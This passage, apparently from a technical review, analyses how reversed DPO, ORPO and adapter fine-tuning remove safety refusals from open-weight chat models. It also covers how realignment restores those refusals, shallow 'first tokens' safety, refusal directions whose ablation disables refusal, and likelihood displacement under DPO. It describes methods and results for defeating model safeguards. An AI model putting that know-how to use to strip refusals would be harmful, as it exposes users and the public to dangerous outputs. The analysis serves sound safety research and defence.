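QLoRA averaged 54.7%, AdaLoRA 50.1% and IA3 36.0%. ORPO has the highest average, but only because of Gemma 2. Without that model, LoRA and ORPO are nearly tied at 75.7% and 74.1%, while DPO raises the average from 37.7% to 47.9%.

Zhang and colleagues describe DPO's strength inconsistently. They place it in a "second tier" with LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA, with average rates between 48% and 59%, but elsewhere call it "largely ineffective" regardless of the amount of data. Their model-by-model figures give DPO an average of 41.6%, which is below that range and closer to IA3's average than to LoRA's. DPO is best described as having a weak but real effect that varied across models. It raised compliance by about 6 points on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, 18 on GLM-4 and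 20 on Gemma 2. "Largely ineffective" is too strong for Gemma 2, where DPO raised compliance about ten-fold, more than any of the four SFT adapters did.

None of the methods caused a collapse like the one Yi and colleagues saw in Llama 2 Chat 13B. The average score on four tests of knowledge, arithmetic, reading and common sense was 74.7 before the attack, 75.7 after DPO, 73.6 after ORPO and 68.5 after LoRA. Much of LoRA's loss came from Llama 3.1 no longer following the required answer format. DPO's apparent gain came almost entirely from arithmetic. Every arithmetic score is a multiple of 1/64, so the test probably had only 64 questions and the gain may well be noise. The four tests also have short answers that a program can mark, so they might not detect the damage to conversation that MT-Bench detected.

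### Does DPO suppress refusals without teaching an alternative?

Zhang and colleagues think reversed DPO makes refusals less probable but gives the model no token-by-token guidance towards a harmful answer, while ORPO's imitation term supplies that guidance. They looked for evidence inside Gemma 2 with the logit lens, a technique that shows which words a network's intermediate layers favour. The original model's later layers favoured words of apology. After DPO they favoured hesitant words, and after ORPO they favoured words belonging to a harmful answer. The paper's main illustration uses a single prompt, so it is suggestive at best.

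The compliance rates for Gemma 2 support the account better. Imitation through a LoRA adapter raised compliance by 7 points and DPO raised it by 20, but ORPO, which combines imitation with preferences, raised it by 77. One would expect this if suppressing the refusal and learning the answer were separate changes and a robust model needed both to comply. On Llama 3.1, imitation alone was enough. However, ORPO also differs from DPO in other ways, such as having no reference model, so a cleaner test would add only an imitation term to DPO.

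The DPO loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable, which allows the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues describe. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a training run in which the preferred answer's probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected answer's probability fell throughout. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) argues that models trained with DPO learn to avoid rejected answers more easily than to produce preferred ones.

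That last argument may not carry over to reversed labels. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of whichever answer is less likely. The ratio of the two sensitivities, preferred to rejected, has the size

π_θ(y_l | x) / π_θ(y_w | x)

In ordinary training, once the rejected answer is less likely than the preferred one, the loss is mostly sensitive to the rejected answer's probability. When reversed DPO begins on a safety-trained model, the rejected refusal is more likely than the preferred harmful answer, so the loss is far more sensitive to the harmful answer's probability. However, the loss pushes the two answers' log-probabilities equally hard in opposite directions, and training changes them by adjusting the network's parameters. How far each one moves therefore depends on the network and cannot be determined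 from the loss alone, so the harmful answer will not necessarily move more.

There are several other possible reasons for DPO's weak showing.

Zhang and colleagues do not report which β they used, and they did not vary it. Kruzhilov's experiments showed that β affects how far a training run of limited length moves a model, so a different value might have changed DPO's place in the ranking. SFT is also harder to compare with the preference methods because its adapters were trained with different settings. DPO and ORPO shared the same settings, so the comparison between them is more informative.

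The rejected answers in the main experiment were largely stock refusals. DPO can reach a low loss on such pairs by suppressing a few familiar phrases, a shortcut that depends on the data as much as on the objective. A second collection of harmful examples produced a similar ranking, with ORPO averaging 61%, LoRA 48% and DPO having only a slight effect. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be the result of one odd dataset, though neither experiment changed the variety of the refusals while holding everything else fixed.

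The 80% compliance of Baichuan 2 Chat 7B shows that reversed DPO can produce harmful answers. A weaker form of the account still holds. Lowering the probability of a refusal is enough when a harmful answer is already almost as likely, but otherwise the probability may go to hesitation or nonsense. A model's initial compliance rate is a poor guide to which case applies. Gemma 2 started as the safest of the four newer models and DPO changed it the most, while Mistral started as the least safe and changed very little.

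The automated judges' labels matched human ones on 84% of a sample of 200 answers. If the disagreement rate was 16% for every method, and every mistake made DPO look weaker and ORPO look stronger, correcting the mistakes would shrink the 34-point gap between the two methods to about 2 points but would not reverse it. Such one-sided errors are unlikely, so the ranking of ORPO above DPO looks reliable. DPO's average gain of 13 points over the original models is less certain, especially if its answers were hesitant and hard to classify. The paper also describes the voting rule inconsistently, as a majority in one place and as "more than two" of three judges in another. Requiring all three to agree would lower every method's figures.

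I would put most weight on the model and the objective together. The evidence against judge error is fairly good, while β remains untested.

### Restoring safety with DPO

Realignment is training that tries to restore safety behaviour to a model that has lost it. Zhang and colleagues applied all six methods to the altered versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, using samples from two public safety datasets. For the preference methods, the safer answer was now the preferred one.

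DPO was the strongest method for repairing Llama 3.1, except on versions altered with LoRA or QLoRA. This exception has no good explanation yet. It can't be explained simply by DPO struggling to undo imitation, because ORPO also trains models to imitate harmful answers, and DPO was still the best method for repairing models altered with ORPO.

Restoring safety with DPO also reduced Llama 3.1's scores on the general tests, generally by more than the other methods did. Gemma 2's scores stayed roughly stable. Gemma 2 provides less evidence about safety, because only ORPO had thoroughly altered it. DPO, ORPO, LoRA and QLoRA each restored some of the safety that version had lost.

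Realignment could also make models less safe, as it did when the researchers applied LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO to versions of Gemma 2 that had resisted the original attack. Llama 3.1 also occasionally became less safe when the attack had used IA3 or DPO and the realignment used a method other than DPO. A developer who receives an untrusted model therefore has good reason to measure its safety before trying to realign it.

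The larger of the two safety datasets restored more safety. It covered 19 categories of harm, while the other covered ten. With the smaller dataset, the SFT adapters lowered compliance by at most 20 points on Llama 3.1 models altered with LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA. In one case, repairing a model with LoRA cut its average score on the general tests from 77.5 to 55.8.

Zhang and colleagues attribute DPO's success at realignment to the variety of safe answers in these datasets. They argue that imitation makes a model copy the wording of particular answers, whereas DPO teaches it a more general preference for the safer one. This is plausible, but their main experiments changed the data and the direction of training together. Removal used specific harmful answers paired with stock refusals, and realignment used varied pairs in which one answer was merely safer than the other. The asymmetry between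 DPO and ORPO could therefore come from the data, the direction or both.

Other work is less favourable to DPO as a safety method. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared it with SFT on refusals and found that DPO changed the network's internal activity less, so safety improved modestly and the model lost little general ability. This is almost the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues saw on Llama 3.1, but one experiment added safety to an existing model, while the other repaired a model after an attack.

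In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied how well six objectives preserve safety while a model learns an ordinary skill such as mathematics. For the preference methods, they used unsafe answers as the rejected responses. With little training, safety depended mainly on the model family and hardly differed between objectives. With more training on mathematics, harmful compliance under jailbreak prompts rose fastest for SFT and DPO, while ORPO ended with the lowest rate, 8.7%.

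That seems to reverse the ranking from the realignment experiments, but the differences are small. Averaged over all amounts of mathematics training, the rates on Llama 3.1 were 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for SFT and 9.1% for DPO. In engineering, law and cybersecurity, the rates for all six objectives fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. Vennemeyer and colleagues also print a DPO formula that leaves out the reference model, so they may not have used standard DPO. Their results are still a reason not to treat DPO as the best objective for safety in general. ORPO's imitation term trains the model to copy whatever the preferred answers contain, so ORPO can remove safety efficiently in one experiment and help to preserve it in another.

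### Repeated removal and repair

Someone may alter an open-weight model again after a developer has repaired it. Zhang and colleagues simulated five rounds of safety removal and realignment on Llama 3.1, using ORPO for both. With the broader safety dataset, removal and repair both tended to become less effective each round, and general ability declined modestly. With the narrower dataset, the first repair lowered harmful compliance only from 74% to 63%, and in later rounds the rate settled at about 77% and hardly changed with training in either direction.

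They also tried repairing the model with the original attack data, swapping the preferred and rejected answers. This restored more safety than either public dataset, so varied data is not always better, at least for ORPO. However, a real defender would rarely have the attacker's data. Even with it, the model did not return to its earlier state, and successive rounds left traces. The exact cancellation described in the previous section applies to an ideal DPO model that uses the altered model as its reference. ORPO has no reference model and also trains the model to imitate the preferred answers during both attack and repair, so there is no reason to expect the two rounds to cancel. These experiments did not test whether repeated rounds of DPO would come closer to cancelling.

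## Why can a short round of training undo refusal?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, reversed DPO raised harmful compliance but left the models' general abilities almost unchanged. A common explanation is that safety fine-tuning mostly changes whether a model uses what it learned in pretraining and leaves that knowledge in place. Training that removes refusals would then only have to change which of two kinds of answer the model gives, because it can already write both.

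Some support for this comes from a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token as it reads a prompt. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examined them in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. Activations at the end of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those a few tokens later grouped by whether the model refused. The two groupings did not always agree, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

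*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, describes such evidence as compatible with the explanation in selected models and settings, but warns that it does not show that post-training changes only style or that safety is just a filter added at the end. More specific accounts place the change in the opening words of an answer, in a bypass around unwanted components, or in one internal feature that many refusals share.

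### The first few tokens

Because each token depends on the ones before it, an answer that begins "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training relies on this effect and mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

Researchers tested models on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Llama 2 Chat 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers then took the pretrained versions, which had no safety training, and had them continue from the first words of a refusal.

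| Pretrained model | Harmful answers with no opening supplied (%) | Harmful answers after the most effective refusal opening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4 | 1.0 |

Pretrained models evidently know how to finish a refusal, so safety training could make a model look safe by making it likely to start with one and changing little else. To test this, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and pretrained versions of a model token by token on prewritten harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. When Llama 2 Chat 7B had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of its outputs were harmful. When it had to continue from the first 40 tokens, 57.0% were.

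Whether an answer turns harmful can depend heavily on how it opens. Suppose a model opens 2% of its answers to harmful requests by complying and the rest with a refusal. If 90% of the answers that open by complying turn harmful, and those that open with a refusal never do, then 1.8% of all its answers to these requests are harmful.

| Answers that open by complying (%) | Share of those that turn harmful (%) | Harmful compliance rate (%) |
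|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 90 | 54 |
| 60 | 10 | 6 |

The first two rows differ only in the opening. In the third row, the model often starts to comply but usually goes on to refuse, as a model with deeper safety training might.

The change between the first two rows is also small as measured by the DPO loss. If all refusals share one opening and all compliant answers share another, raising harmful compliance from 2% to 60% multiplies the odds of complying by about 74, which adds 4.3 to the log-odds. With β = 0.1 and no change in the later tokens, this gives reversed DPO a margin of 0.43 and lowers its loss only from 0.693 to 0.50.

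Qi and colleagues saw a similarly fast change in a real model, though with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 Chat 7B on a small set of harmful answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens of the training answers, to which the safe model had assigned the lowest probability. The model's predictions also changed most at those tokens.

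### Why training concentrates on the opening

Part of the reason is the training data. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write demonstrations have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to always open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what would have followed. This explanation fits DPO less well, because a fixed set of preference pairs can contain whole harmful answers that the model learns to avoid.

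Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation that covers both SFT and DPO. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and so is the gradient of that log-probability. The network gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, the slope of its log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p. The slope is therefore 0.98 for a refusal's first token with a probability of 0.02, but only 0.02 for a later token with a probability of 0.98. Once a refusal or a harmful answer has begun, most of the rest is predictable, so both halves of the DPO gradient act most strongly on the opening.

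Lyu and colleagues prove that, if later tokens are nearly certain, a limited number of small SFT or DPO updates barely changes the model's predictions at those positions. They checked the assumption on pretrained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled at around 0.5, well short of certainty. At 0.5, a token's gradient is still half its maximum, and an answer has far more late tokens than early ones. The proof therefore helps explain why training tends to change later tokens less, but it overstates how small that change is. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens along the answer.

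The same gradient helps to explain how training on some requests can weaken refusals of others. Take one preference pair with prompt x, safe answer s and harmful answer h, and a second harmful request x′ to which the model would give the refusal s′. After a small step of reversed DPO on the pair, with step size ε, the change in log π_θ(s′ | x′) is approximately

ε · β · σ(m) · ∇ log π_θ(s′ | x′) · [ ∇ log π_θ(h | x) − ∇ log π_θ(s | x) ]

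where m is the safety-training margin, as before. The product of the two gradients is large and positive when the same changes to the network would make both refusals more likely. The second term in the brackets has a minus sign, so in that case lowering s also lowers s′. Two refusals that open with the same stock phrase probably overlap in this way, because the network does not store a separate "I cannot" for every topic.

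Shared openings cannot fully explain why a short round of training undoes refusal. Llama 2 Chat 7B has very uniform refusals, and six SFT updates removed most of them, but reversed DPO did not make the model any more compliant in Yi and colleagues' experiments. This may be because reversed DPO, unlike SFT, can lower its loss by shifting probability from the stock refusal to a different refusal.

### Protecting the opening tokens

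If safety depends so heavily on the opening, protecting the opening should protect safety. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified form of SFT that limits how far each token's probability can rise. For token t of a training answer, the loss is

L_t = −(2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log[ π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_safe(y_t | x, y_<t) ] )

where y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t and π_safe is a frozen copy of the safety-trained model. This resembles the DPO loss, but it compares one token with its earlier probability and has no rejected answer. Its gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

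w_t = 2σ( −β_t · d_t )

where d_t is the rise in the token's log-probability since training began. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. After a rise of 3 units, the weight is 0.36 on the first token, 0.005 on the next four and 0.85 on later ones. The model can therefore go on learning the body of an answer after the opening has almost stopped moving.

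Before this training, harmful compliance was 1.5% for Llama 2 Chat 7B and 1.8% for Gemma 7B. The table gives the rates afterwards, in per cent.

| Training data | Llama 2, ordinary SFT | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary SFT | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
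| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Training on harmless data also weakened Llama 2's refusals, and the constraint prevented most of that loss. The constraint only slightly reduced performance on summaries and database queries, but Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics rose to only 37.4%, compared with 41.7% under ordinary SFT. Even with the constraint, two other kinds of harmful training data raised Llama 2's rate of harmful responses to between 8% and 11%.

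These results are good evidence that the opening tokens matter, since the constraint left the later tokens fairly free to change. Like IPO's target, the constraint works as a safeguard only where the developer controls the loss, as in a commercial fine-tuning service. Qi and colleagues tested it only with SFT, so their results do not show how well it would hold against reversed DPO.

In another experiment, they trained Llama 2 Chat 7B to return to a refusal after the beginning of a harmful answer. When answers were started with five harmful tokens, the share of harmful outputs fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Safety training can therefore affect more of an answer than it usually does. The retrained model lost less of its safety behaviour when fine-tuned on harmless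 data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals. Lyu and colleagues add that extending safety training deeper into answers is an incomplete goal, because a model tends to continue harmful text wherever in an answer it begins.

### Toxic components that DPO left in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO changes a network's parameters. They examined abusive language in GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model that was never taught to refuse. They first located groups of parameters, which they call toxic vectors, that make abusive words more likely when active. They then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences.

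After direct preference optimisation, the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abusive text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed, and every part of the network still pointed in nearly the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical direction. However, many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations, which triggered the toxic vectors less often and less strongly. Editing a handful of the network's components brought the score back to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had before the edit.

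Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the changes small. That penalty is only implicit in DPO, so the amount of training may have mattered as much.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) challenges Lee and colleagues' account of how DPO makes a model less toxic. It set the activity of toxic neurons in several pretrained models to the level found after DPO, without making DPO's other changes. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of DPO's effect must have come from elsewhere in the network. The finding does not contradict Lee and colleagues' more important result. Their edit brought toxic text back, which showed that the model could still produce it after DPO. But toxic language in GPT-2 is only loosely comparable to refusal in a modern chat model, which has to recognise a harmful request before it can decline it.

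### Does refusal depend on one internal feature?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, some trained with preference optimisation and others only with fine-tuning. By comparing each model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, the researchers found a single direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the activations that can be present more or less strongly. Removing this direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

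The effect of removing the direction varied between models. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, three Qwen models then complied with 78% to 84%. Three Llama 2 models complied with only 4% to 23% when given their usual system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They complied much more often without that prompt, which suggests that written instructions can sustain some refusals when the direction is gone.

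Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. In every model they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that controlled refusal, both separately and when mixed. They also found directions that were independent in a stricter sense, meaning that removing one did not change how strongly the others were present. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these independent directions together ended more refusals than removing the original single direction.

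The original direction also affects more than refusal. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed it from Gemma 2 9B, the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing a direction found by their own method lowered the score only to 56.7.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Models decline or should decline each set for a different reason, from harmful requests to questions with missing information. Each set had its own direction, and in Gemma 2 the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Strengthening almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models worded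 the refusal.

Removing a direction derived from one set usually left most refusals intact. In Gemma 2, no such direction ended more than about 14% of refusals. But removing a direction derived from all 11 sets together ended 81% of refusals in Gemma 2, 70% in Llama 3 and 87% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a core and add features of their own, which fits the evidence better than a single mechanism or entirely separate ones.

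A shared core would also strengthen the gradient argument. If refusals of two unrelated requests depend on the same feature, training that weakens it for one will tend to weaken it for the other, even when the refusals are worded differently. Removing a feature by editing the model directly shows that refusals depend on it, but not that DPO works by changing it. Zhang and colleagues' examination of Gemma 2's internals is too limited to settle whether DPO does.

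### Newer models and different training

Much of the evidence for these accounts comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, but some newer work tests whether refusal has to be so concentrated. In *INSEP* (2026), a paper from J.P. Morgan Chase, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues trained eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. Their method makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the usual refusal direction, while training the model to keep refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. It ranked first among seven defences on a combined measure of safety and answer quality. Refusal can therefore survive the loss of a direction that would normally control it, if training prepares the model for this. The tests covered direct edits and supplied openings but not harmful fine-tuning, so they don't show whether such a model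 would also resist a short round of reversed DPO.

Training also affects where in an answer the safety change appears. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation and then a decision before it responds. The difference between the trained and untrained versions is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The paper still describes this as an early intervention at a few positions, so the method changes how the answer opens more than it adds a safeguard of equal strength throughout.

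Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, may have a related weakness in how they respond to prompts. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that safety training teaches them to respond to superficial features of a prompt, such as its formatting, because these predict refusal in the training data and are easier to learn than harmful intent. Once learning these features has reduced the loss, little gradient remains for learning to recognise harmful intent. The mathematical support for this argument is a heuristic analysis of a simplified model, so it is weaker evidence than the measurements on Llama 2 and Gemma.

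## Can well-meant preference training weaken refusal by accident?

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had no other goal, and they did not reverse any labels. They attribute the fall to likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less probable during DPO even though the loss improves.

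The earlier worked example, with β = 0.1, shows how the loss allows this.

| | Refusal (preferred), log-probability | Harmful answer (rejected), log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −20 | −25 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training without displacement | −18 | −35 | 1.2 | 0.263 |
| After training with displacement | −24 | −41 | 1.2 | 0.263 |

In the last row, the refusal is about 55 times less probable than before training. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so any probability the pair loses must go to other answers. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, such as the same refusal in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

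A single refusal with a log-probability of −20 has a probability of about two in a billion, so lowering it frees almost no probability for other responses. Displacement matters because similar answers depend on the same parameters, so a change that makes one refusal less likely can also make many others less likely.

### How "Yes" can gain from a choice between "No" and "Never"

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could construct. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the model answered with a single token. After SFT, they trained it with DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens, and repeated this with different prompts.

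| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability (%) | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 96 to 27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85 to 1 | "Yes", and other forms of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65 to 44 | "Yes" and "yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99 to 3 | Other forms of "yes" |
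| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98 to 39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

The other forms are separate tokens for the same word, such as a lower-case version or one with a space in front. Words of opposite meaning gained probability only when the preferred and rejected tokens were close in meaning.

The effect looks less dramatic in the detailed results. The table measures each fall from a high point in training to a later low, and in the first row "Yes" still ended 18 points above where it began. The reversal of meaning is real, but it was often brief. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" gained an average of 40 points after five updates, but after 25 updates other forms of "no" had gained instead. In Gemma and Llama, opposite words were among the biggest gainers in only a few runs. IPO did not prevent the reversal either. In OLMo, "No" fell from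 88% to 1% while "Yes" and "Sure" gained.

The explanation lies in how a language model scores tokens. It summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and holds another list, W, for every token. The score of a token is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single pair of one-token answers, the log-probability of any other token z changes in proportion to

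W_z · ( W_preferred − W_rejected )

plus an amount that is the same for all such tokens.

Suppose each list has only one entry, which measures agreement, and the values are 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". Subtracting the value for "Never" from the value for "No" gives +1, which points towards agreement. If training changes only h, the probabilities move as follows.

| h | Yes (%) | No (%) | Never (%) | Log-probability of No minus that of Never |
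|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 26.8 | 72.7 | −1 |
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 97.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" widens throughout training, so the DPO loss keeps falling, yet "Yes" ends up with nearly all the probability. Real models use lists with thousands of entries, and training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which helps the preferred token. But the subtraction still removes what two similar tokens have in common, here their negative meaning, and what remains may favour a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

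### Training that reduced refusals

The main safety experiment used Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 450 unsafe requests, and had each model write two answers to every prompt. An automatic judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model ranked them.

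After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts, though there were only about 65. The preferred answers also became less probable, as the theory predicts. After training, the models complied with some prompts they had refused twice before.

Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Such a pair shows which refusal the reward model scored higher but gives no information about whether to refuse. Choosing at random between answers of the same kind gave similar results, so the reward model's choices between such answers were not the cause.

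The DPO gradient is the difference between the gradients of the two answers. If two refusals begin with the same words, the terms for those words are identical and cancel, so training does not directly reinforce the opening, on which refusal largely depends. Training can still lower the loss by separating the refusals by their later wording, but the parameter changes that do this may also make refusing less likely. The main alternative to refusing a request is answering it, which is presumably why so much of the lost probability went to harmful answers.

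This account doesn't explain every case. Razin and colleagues also trained on only the pairs in which neither answer was a refusal, and refusal rates fell there too. Both answers losing probability were compliant, so refusals might have been expected to rise. The researchers' theory predicts when the preferred answer will lose probability, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say in general which answers will gain it.

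They do not claim that DPO always has this effect, and the safety gains described earlier show that it does not. Displacement is also only one possible cause. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that preference tuning against needless refusals can also reduce refusal of harmful requests.

### The CHES score

If similar pairs cause displacement, a developer could look for them before training. Razin and colleagues derive a measure for this from their theory, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

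CHES = H(y_w) · H(y_l) − H(y_w) · H(y_w)

H(y) is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of answer y. The first term measures how well the two answers' hidden states align, and the second subtracts the preferred answer's alignment with itself. Identical answers score zero. A higher score means that the pair is more similar and that more displacement is expected. The score depends on the model as well as the text, so a pair that is harmless for one model can cause problems for another.

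Longer rejected answers tend to raise the score, because inner products between hidden states are nearly always positive in current models (over 99% in Llama 3 8B on one dataset). For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues therefore replaced each sum of hidden states with an average over the answer's tokens.

| Rejected answer | Average hidden state | Score from averages | Score from sums |
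|---|---|---|---|
| Another refusal, 10 tokens | (3, 0.5) | −0.5 | −50 |
| Harmful answer, 20 tokens | (1, 3) | −4 | 200 |

When the preferred refusal is 10 tokens long, the version based on sums ranks the harmful answer as the more similar of the two only because it is longer. The version based on averages ranks the harmful answer as the less similar, which is the sensible order.

The derivation treats every hidden state as a quantity that training can adjust freely, considers only the change at one instant, and replaces a set of coefficients, which the researchers found to be mostly positive, with ones. Despite these simplifications, the score predicted displacement well in practice. Razin and colleagues split general preference data into groups by CHES score and trained three models on each group separately. The preferred answers' probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and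 rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted displacement.

### Filtering the data or adding an SFT term

Razin and colleagues then repeated the refusal training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that displacement returned and refusals declined again. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have the lowest scores, so removing pairs in which both answers refuse or both comply might achieve much of the benefit without calculating scores.

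The alternative is to keep all the data and add an SFT term to the loss:

L = L_DPO − λ · log π_θ(y_w | x)

This term rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer probable, much as the imitation term in ORPO does. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) mention in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron added such a term. The two trained models in the first table of this section had the same DPO loss but would have different values of the SFT term.

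| | Total loss, λ = 0.1 | Total loss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.693 | 20.693 |
| After training without displacement | 2.063 | 18.263 |
| After training with displacement | 2.663 | 24.263 |

Displacement raises the total loss at λ = 1 but still lowers it slightly at λ = 0.1, so a small weight discourages displacement without preventing it.

In the refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering raised them more. The comparison was reasonably fair because the researchers tried several weights for the SFT term and kept the one that produced the most refusals. Filtering probably worked better because the SFT term protects the preferred refusal but leaves the uninformative pairs in the data. However, a developer who filters out at least 85% of a safety dataset may lose coverage of some kinds of harm.

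Better pairs can also avoid the problem. Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled refusals and compliant answers from a variety of other models. The preferred answers became more probable, and the refusal rate did not fall. However, these runs also used smaller updates, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Their choice of data also conflicts with the finding in the *Index SLM Technical Report* that refusals written by people made a model refuse too much. The safest reading of both results is that a model can write its own refusals, provided that each is paired with an answer that doesn't refuse.

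### When a falling probability is harmless

A developer should not try to keep the preferred answer as probable as possible regardless of the other effects. Shi and colleagues trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a third preference method, and compared their answers with those of other chat models. A higher probability for the preferred answers went with better recall of facts, but not reliably with better answers overall. A slightly lower probability tended to make the output more varied and to improve performance on new prompts.

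They propose two warning signs that the decline has gone too far, both based on the ten most probable next tokens. The first is a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly those ten tokens share probability. Entropy should rise as the preferred answers lose probability, because their tokens' lead over the alternatives narrows. If it falls instead, other tokens have started to dominate. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which means that the output is becoming more random. Both signs come from tests of general answer quality, so neither would necessarily reveal a model that had switched from confident refusals to confident compliance.

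### Dual-objective optimisation

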